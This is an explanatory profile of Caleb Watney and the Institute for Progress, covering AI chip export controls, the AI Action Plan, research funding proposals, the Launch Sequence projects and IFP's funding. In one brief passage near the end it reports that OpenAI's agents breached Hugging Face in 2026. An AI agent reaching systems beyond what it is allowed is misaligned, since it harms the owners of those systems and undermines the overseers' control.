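In March 2025 the Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones" in its advice to the White House on a national AI plan. These would be regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The government would offer federal land, use emergency powers to speed up permits, and give the projects priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers.

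In return, companies would have to protect their sites well enough to resist state-backed hackers and saboteurs. IFP argued that companies spend too little on this because they are racing one another, and a firm that slows down to improve security may fall behind. A condition on government help would apply to every firm that took it. But a company that could find power and permits elsewhere could refuse, so the help has to be worth more than the security costs.

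### Selling fewer chips to China

Export controls have barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In autumn 2025 the administration considered an exception for the B30A, a planned NVIDIA chip with about half the power and price of its best model, the B300. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, estimated how such sales would affect the American lead. They converted every chip into the equivalent number of B300s.

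In one of their more cautious scenarios, the calculation for 2026 runs as follows:

1. American companies plan to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents, of which NVIDIA makes 4.34 million.
2. Buyers in the United States get 75% of the planned total, or 5.17 million. Buyers in allied and other countries get the rest.
3. China buys 26% of NVIDIA's planned output, or 1.13 million. This was China's share of NVIDIA's revenue before the 2022 controls.
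4. Chinese companies make another 167,000 themselves, which brings China's total to 1.30 million.
5. The United States therefore gets 5.17 ÷ 1.30, or 4.0 times as much new computing power as China.

This assumes that NVIDIA can make extra chips for China. If it can't, every chip sold there is one fewer for other customers, and the advantage drops to 3.3. The other results below use the same method and also assume that production can expand.

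| What happens in 2026 | China's new computing power (million B300-equivalents) | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 0.17 | 31 times |
| No sales, but China smuggles in 4% of US output | 0.44 | 11.7 times |
| China buys 26% of NVIDIA's planned output | 1.30 | 4.0 times |
| China buys 45% of NVIDIA's planned output | 2.12 | 2.4 times |

IFP's summary compared a ratio of 31 under perfect enforcement with a ratio of 4 under open sales. With smuggling at the paper's estimated level for 2024, the first ratio falls to about 12, which is still much higher than 4. These ratios cover only one year's new chips. The paper's estimate of the existing American lead in AI supercomputing is about five to one, so the total gap would change more slowly. The B30A's price and performance were also known only from rumours.

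The administration decided against exporting the B30A in November 2025, but the next month it agreed to license the H200, an older and less powerful NVIDIA chip. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) came out just before the H200 news.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics say export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the controls shut American suppliers out of the top of the world's largest chip market and leave it to increasingly capable Chinese rivals. DeepSeek and Alibaba built strong models despite the controls, and another Chinese company, Zhipu, built one with Huawei chips.

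Adamson and colleagues replied that Huawei has plenty of customers but too little manufacturing capacity. They put its 2025 output at 1% to 4% of American production. They also expected Beijing to guarantee buyers for Chinese chips whatever NVIDIA was allowed to sell. They preferred to hold Huawei back by ending sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips, including older lithography tools that China could still buy.

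This reply is good for the next few years but weaker in the long run, when money and experience from a protected market could help Huawei solve its production problems. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The United States should protect its present lead if AI becomes decisive within a few years, but a strong Chinese chip industry may matter more if progress takes decades.

Forecasts made in 2025 support IFP's position on near-term production. Adamson and colleagues used two forecasts for 2026, which put Huawei's output at 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% to 2% of the American total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls are working. But nobody can observe how quickly Huawei would have grown without the controls, so its low output doesn't settle whether they are speeding up its growth.

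National totals may also be the wrong measure of the American lead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading developer. IFP's ratios don't measure that, because they don't show how China would divide its chips among companies.

A large lead in chips may produce a smaller lead in models. Adamson and colleagues themselves noted that DeepSeek had matched its American competitors' efficiency in 2025. China would still need chips to run its models for large numbers of users.

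### What reached the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, four months after IFP sent its advice. The plan includes much of what IFP wanted. It calls for faster data-centre permits, support for open models and research into how AI systems work internally. It also calls for government testing of frontier models for security risks, stronger enforcement of chip controls and an end to loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment.

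Special Compute Zones do not appear in it. The White House wanted to keep equipment from hostile countries out of American data centres and to write standards for high-security sites. IFP had wanted companies to get faster permits in return for defending against hackers, but the White House backed faster building without that condition.

The plan omits skilled immigration, though IFP had made attracting "superstar" AI talent one of its six priorities. The plan's sections on workers are about training Americans. According to the Economic Innovation Group, the White House's later framework for AI legislation also left out support for the AI workforce.

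The matches are weak evidence of IFP's influence. Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments* (2025) reported the number of comments the White House received, and chip controls were already nearly three years old. In Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, one of the plan's drafters credited feedback from officials across the government. IFP collected more than 4,700 of the recommendations in a searchable database, which a researcher could use to check how many other groups had asked for the same things. A distinctive phrase or an idea that nobody else had proposed would be better evidence, as with X-Labs. Special Compute Zones would have been the obvious candidate for such a match.

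Including a policy in the AI Action Plan did not guarantee that it would last. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations. But the White House had promised in July 2025 to deny rivals advanced computing power, and five months later it agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to China.

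## What does he want done about the risks of advanced AI, and how independent is the work?

Watney wants the government to fund research that makes AI systems easier to understand and protect. He made the case to the House science committee in October 2023, as IFP's co-CEO. Watney (2023), in *Written Testimony of Caleb Watney*, began by asking why the government should fund AI when companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

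He argued that companies invest in what they can sell. They work harder on finding commercial uses for a model than on learning how it reaches its decisions, and they publicise the tests that make their own models look good. Models' capabilities had therefore grown much faster than their reliability or security. He thought public research money could correct this, as decades of federal spending had helped to do for solar and wind power.

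The argument is less obvious for security, because a company whose best model is stolen suffers badly itself, but much of the damage would fall on others. Watney noted that the US had worked hard to keep leading models from China through export controls, and a successful theft would undo part of that work.

He had worked on a similar idea a few months earlier. In June 2023 he and Tim Hwang, now a senior technology fellow at IFP, answered a DARPA request about the ethical, legal and social effects of new technologies. Watney referred the committee to their response, *How DARPA Can Proactively Shape Emerging Technologies*, for more ways government funders could shape AI.

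### Four research priorities

Watney asked Congress to fund four kinds of research:

- **Interpretability** is the attempt to work out how a model produces its outputs. He wanted a programme on the scale of the Human Genome Project, since the knowledge would be useful whatever people feared from AI.
- **Defensive cybersecurity** would protect models from theft and protect everyone else from attackers who use them. Anthropic's chief executive had said that a state determined to steal the company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, would succeed. Watney's preferred remedy was "confidential computing", which keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running. It was still immature and slowed models down considerably.
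- **Evaluation** would replace easy multiple-choice tests with ones closer to real work. He admired the public leaderboard that a federal standards agency runs for face recognition software.
- **Privacy-preserving methods** would let developers train models without direct access to people's sensitive data. They could also let a developer prove facts about a model, for example that it followed certain safeguards in training.

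As Watney admitted, the genome comparison is loose. Geneticists knew what a finished sequence would look like, but nobody has agreed on what a complete explanation of an AI model would contain.

To pay for this work, Watney suggested giving academics access to public computing power and using Other Transaction Authority for flexible agreements. He also wanted agencies to work out how companies should share models with outside testers. He said the government could pool its money with philanthropies and AI companies. OpenAI had set up a $1 million grant programme for defensive cybersecurity, which he called "orders of magnitude too small".

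He also wanted industry experts on the panels that review grants. They would know which proposals were technically realistic. But seats on the panels, together with joint funding, would give AI companies a say in research meant to cover the work they neglect. Watney didn't suggest any safeguard against that.

### Does governance have to wait for technology?

Watney ended by telling the committee that "governance is downstream of technological feasibility". He meant that governments can only set standards that somebody is able to meet. A rule requiring companies to encrypt model weights at all times would be unreasonable if encryption made training impossibly slow, but the government could require it once encryption became fast enough. Similarly, a law against deploying dangerous models is hard to enforce without a trustworthy test for danger.

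This is a good reason to fund the research early, but a weaker reason to put off rules. Many rules are already feasible, such as a duty to report serious accidents or let inspectors in. Rules can also lead to new technology. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within a few years, before they had a practical way to do it, and they soon adopted the catalytic converter.

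The principle also doesn't settle who should pay when a model causes harm. If developers had to pay, they would have a stronger reason to do the safety research themselves, and the market failure Watney described would shrink. It doesn't settle whether companies should pause when safety research falls behind, either. More funding closes that gap only if the research then advances faster than the models.

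In his testimony, Watney took no position on licences, liability or a pause. He said better technology would make the tradeoffs "much less severe" but would not remove them.

### The 2025 research plan

The Institute for Progress (IFP) takes the same approach in *Catalyzing a Golden Age*, its June 2025 response to a White House request for ideas on a national AI research plan. IFP submitted the response as an organisation and lists it among Watney's work.

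IFP again asked for a genome project for interpretability, but now wanted defence agencies to coordinate it and fund it through prizes and promises to buy successful tools. Researchers disagreed about which methods would work, and prizes would let the government avoid choosing one. But a prize needs an agreed test of success, and researchers may disagree about that too.

IFP also proposed research on chips that can help verify their location. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An exporter could use this to check that a chip sold to a friendly country had not ended up in China.

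In 2023, Watney told Congress that public concern about biased models was justified, and he made personal privacy one of his four priorities. The 2025 response had no section on either. It still included privacy technology, but for a new purpose: data centres abroad could use it to prove, without revealing their customers' work, that they weren't training advanced models for Chinese developers. IFP presented this as a complement to the Trump administration's own priorities.

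### The Launch Sequence

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) turned the approach into a set of projects called *The Launch Sequence*. It began with 16 proposals, each by outside experts or IFP staff, for things that companies would not build soon enough by themselves. Watney wrote the one on X-Labs. Fist, Burga and Hwang wrote the foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, and Watney gave them feedback on it.

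Their main idea is that the order in which technologies arrive matters. AI that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or owners fix them, so the defensive use should come first. They accept the criticism that AI safety proposals often rely on "brittle, top-down control", such as licensing every model above a certain size. They also think safety researchers have paid too little attention to defending a world where dangerous capabilities have already spread.

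They make an exception for parts of biology, where an engineered virus could spread faster than anyone could roll out vaccines or air disinfection. They also want to restrict access there, by having companies that make DNA to order screen their orders and customers.

One of the security projects is the Institute for Progress' *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry. Much of the world's software is written in C and C++, programming languages that let a program read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory. Attackers exploit such mistakes, which account for about 70% of the security flaws in C and C++ code. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them before the program runs. Translating old code into Rust used to take expert programmers years, but AI can now do much of the work.

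Bradley and Sastry proposed a focused research organisation to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030. It would choose neglected libraries that many other programs depend on, translate them with AI, test that the new versions behave like the old ones, and help the volunteer maintainers switch. It would cost about $100 million, of which government would pay $50 million to $75 million.

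They estimated that the project would save $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, and that each flaw costs $3,000 to fix. Removing a flaw would then save $27,000, so the project would have to remove about 75,000 memory flaws, or one for about every 1,300 lines, to save $2 billion. The estimate depends heavily on how many flaws the chosen libraries contain.

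They acknowledged that attackers would turn to other weaknesses and that organisations often fail to install safer software. The flaw in Log4j, their example of a neglected library, was not a memory flaw, so translating the library into Rust would not necessarily have prevented that attack.

Another project would protect AI systems from the most capable governments. Nevo's plan, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, covers hardware, software, people, buildings and day-to-day security operations. Nevo took the term "Security Level 5" from a 2024 report by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) define the level as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. In its June 2025 response, IFP had aimed one level lower, at stopping routine attacks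 by such hackers, and said that no AI training data centre had reached even that level.

### Which projects found builders or money?

In January 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) reported that Bradley had won grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore starting a nonprofit for the Great Refactor. It also said that a new philanthropic fund, based on a proposal to learn from old drug applications, would buy technical documents from biotech companies, and that congressional staff were drafting a bill on automated checks of scientific results. IFP credited Watney's X-Labs proposal with inspiring the NSF programme and a bipartisan bill.

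The Bradley grants are a start, but they pay for exploring an organisation, not for translating 100 million lines of code. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. So the industry pays for some of this work, but the donation was only an eighth of the Great Refactor's budget. The $12.5 million excludes what the companies spend on security themselves.

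Security Level 5 has advanced further, but IFP's role is unclear. Thiergart and colleagues published a first standard in May 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including AI company decision-makers and data-centre operators, are helping to develop a roadmap. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, sets out a design for sites that run trained models. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. RAND says operators could build it with existing technology. RAND coined the name, and Nevo was working on the subject there, so much of this might have happened without the IFP essay.

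IFP has also changed how it describes the collection. In August 2025 the foreword introduced ideas "to accelerate AI for science and security". By January 2026 the aim was to prepare the world for advanced AI, and IFP later revised the foreword to match. It also added a third category, adapting institutions, to science and security. The new aim can include projects that help society cope with AI but don't speed up its use, although IFP still writes about accelerating progress on the collection's front page.

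### Binding rules, or fewer obstacles?

People who want binding rules now can accept everything Watney says about research and still find research inadequate. Research produces a safer method, but a company under pressure from competitors may not use it. IFP had made almost the same point about data-centre security in March 2025. Timing is also a problem, because Bradley and Sastry's project would take three to five years, while companies release more capable models every few months.

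A 2026 incident strengthened this case. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. A binding rule could require such an investigation and stop the company from choosing its own investigators.

The opposite view is that fear of AI already threatens progress. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration opposes regulation because regulation might let China catch up, and worries that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that depends on AI shares. The China argument is the better of the two, because American rules would not bind Chinese developers and the US might lose its influence over how the technology develops.

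There is also a humanitarian argument for speed, made in *Preparing for Launch*, the foreword to the Institute for Progress' Launch Sequence. A set of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and adult tuberculosis, could save about 3.6 million lives a year. If AI would bring them sooner, delaying AI would mean more deaths. But *Preparing for Launch* attributes the wait for these technologies mainly to slow drug approval and weak commercial incentives, and a rule for the largest general-purpose models would affect neither.

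IFP's position is between these two. It supports binding rules in particular areas, such as chip exports and DNA orders, and wants security conditions on data centres that take government help. For the models, it prefers research and testing. That is sensible if the dangers arrive gradually, because the research would improve later rules. If they arrive within two or three years, as some supporters of binding rules fear, most of the projects would finish too late.

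### His job at Coefficient Giving

Watney now has much more money to direct. Coefficient Giving announced on 9 July 2026 that he would be its first managing director of public policy, in charge of US AI policy, the Abundance and Growth Fund and government relations. He took over US AI policy from Luke Muehlhauser, whose team now concentrates on AI governance and international policy. Muehlhauser's team may still make some US grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually handle them all.

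In the announcement, Watney said that dealing with AI would take "wise, capable institutions", many of which don't exist yet, and that philanthropy should help create them. He wanted carefully checked ideas ready and thoughtful people available to debate the tradeoffs. This is IFP's method on a larger scale, and he said he hoped to spread what he had learned there. He did not say which AI rules he would support.

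He also rejoined Matt Clancy, a former IFP colleague who runs the Abundance and Growth Fund. IFP's staff page listed Clancy as a senior fellow while he was already working for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

### Who pays for IFP?

The Institute for Progress names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its supporters. It refuses money from companies and foreign governments. Public records give these amounts:

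- **2021:** Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* grant record for October shows $2,215,000 over a year and a half, for policy work on subjects such as immigration and scientific research.
- **By July 2022:** EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* page lists $480,000 from the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It also lists further support from FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, from Patrick Collison and his brother John, and from Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen's grant programme.
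- **2023:** Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* record for that year shows three grants totalling $9,341,660 over three years. Good Ventures' *Institute for Progress* entry, from the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, shows $7.8 million in March 2023, so the total apparently grew later.

The Open Philanthropy grants total about $11.6 million. IFP spent $3.6 million in 2024, according to its tax filing on the nonprofit data site Siviq. If spread evenly, the 2023 grants would provide $3.1 million a year, or 87% of its 2024 spending. Actual payments may have been uneven, and IFP had other donors, but it would have struggled to replace Open Philanthropy.

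IFP's 2024 revenue of $1.1 million makes its finances look worse than they were. Nonprofits usually record all of a multi-year grant when the donor promises it, and IFP began 2024 with $5.2 million still to collect.

A related advocacy organisation, IFP Action, received another $500,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, according to Cause IQ, which also tracks nonprofits.

### Does one group of donors shape AI policy?

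Critics of effective altruism say that a small network of donors and researchers has too much influence over AI policy. In an early tax filing, published by Intellispect, IFP said it brought the best ideas from the "progress studies and effective altruism communities" to policymakers. In its 2024 filing, it described itself only as a non-partisan think tank for innovation policy.

The criticism became an official campaign in September 2026. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military, as Forlini reported. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called the movement's ideology dangerous. None of these remarks mentioned Watney or IFP.

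Opponents of the campaign reply that it distracts from a fear most Americans share. In a Politico poll, 63% said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so the worry isn't limited to a few donors. This fairly answers the administration, but it doesn't address whether too few donors decide which AI policies get researched and promoted.

Stan raised the related problem that independent scrutiny of AI companies may come to depend on those companies' success. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's agents, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive said he expected new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public as planned.

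IFP's ban on corporate donations doesn't remove that problem, because IFP can refuse OpenAI's money and still help decide where the OpenAI Foundation's money goes. IFP asked for new Launch Sequence proposals in January 2026 partly because the foundation had promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, is one of the collection's advisers.

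IFP says that the vast majority of its funding is not tied to particular projects, so donors do not choose its papers. A think tank that needs its largest donor to renew a grant may still avoid conclusions the donor would dislike. IFP also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which it reviews every year with its managers and directors. The policy matters more now that one of those directors works for a major funder. The July announcement did not specify whether Watney would stay out of decisions on grants to IFP.

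The grants, the job and the board seat are on record, but the claim that donors changed what Watney or IFP recommended is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Watney was already writing about AI, immigration and government data in 2018, three years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to IFP. His work on AI risk came after the grant, but it also came in 2023, when ChatGPT and its rivals made AI risk a major subject in Congress.
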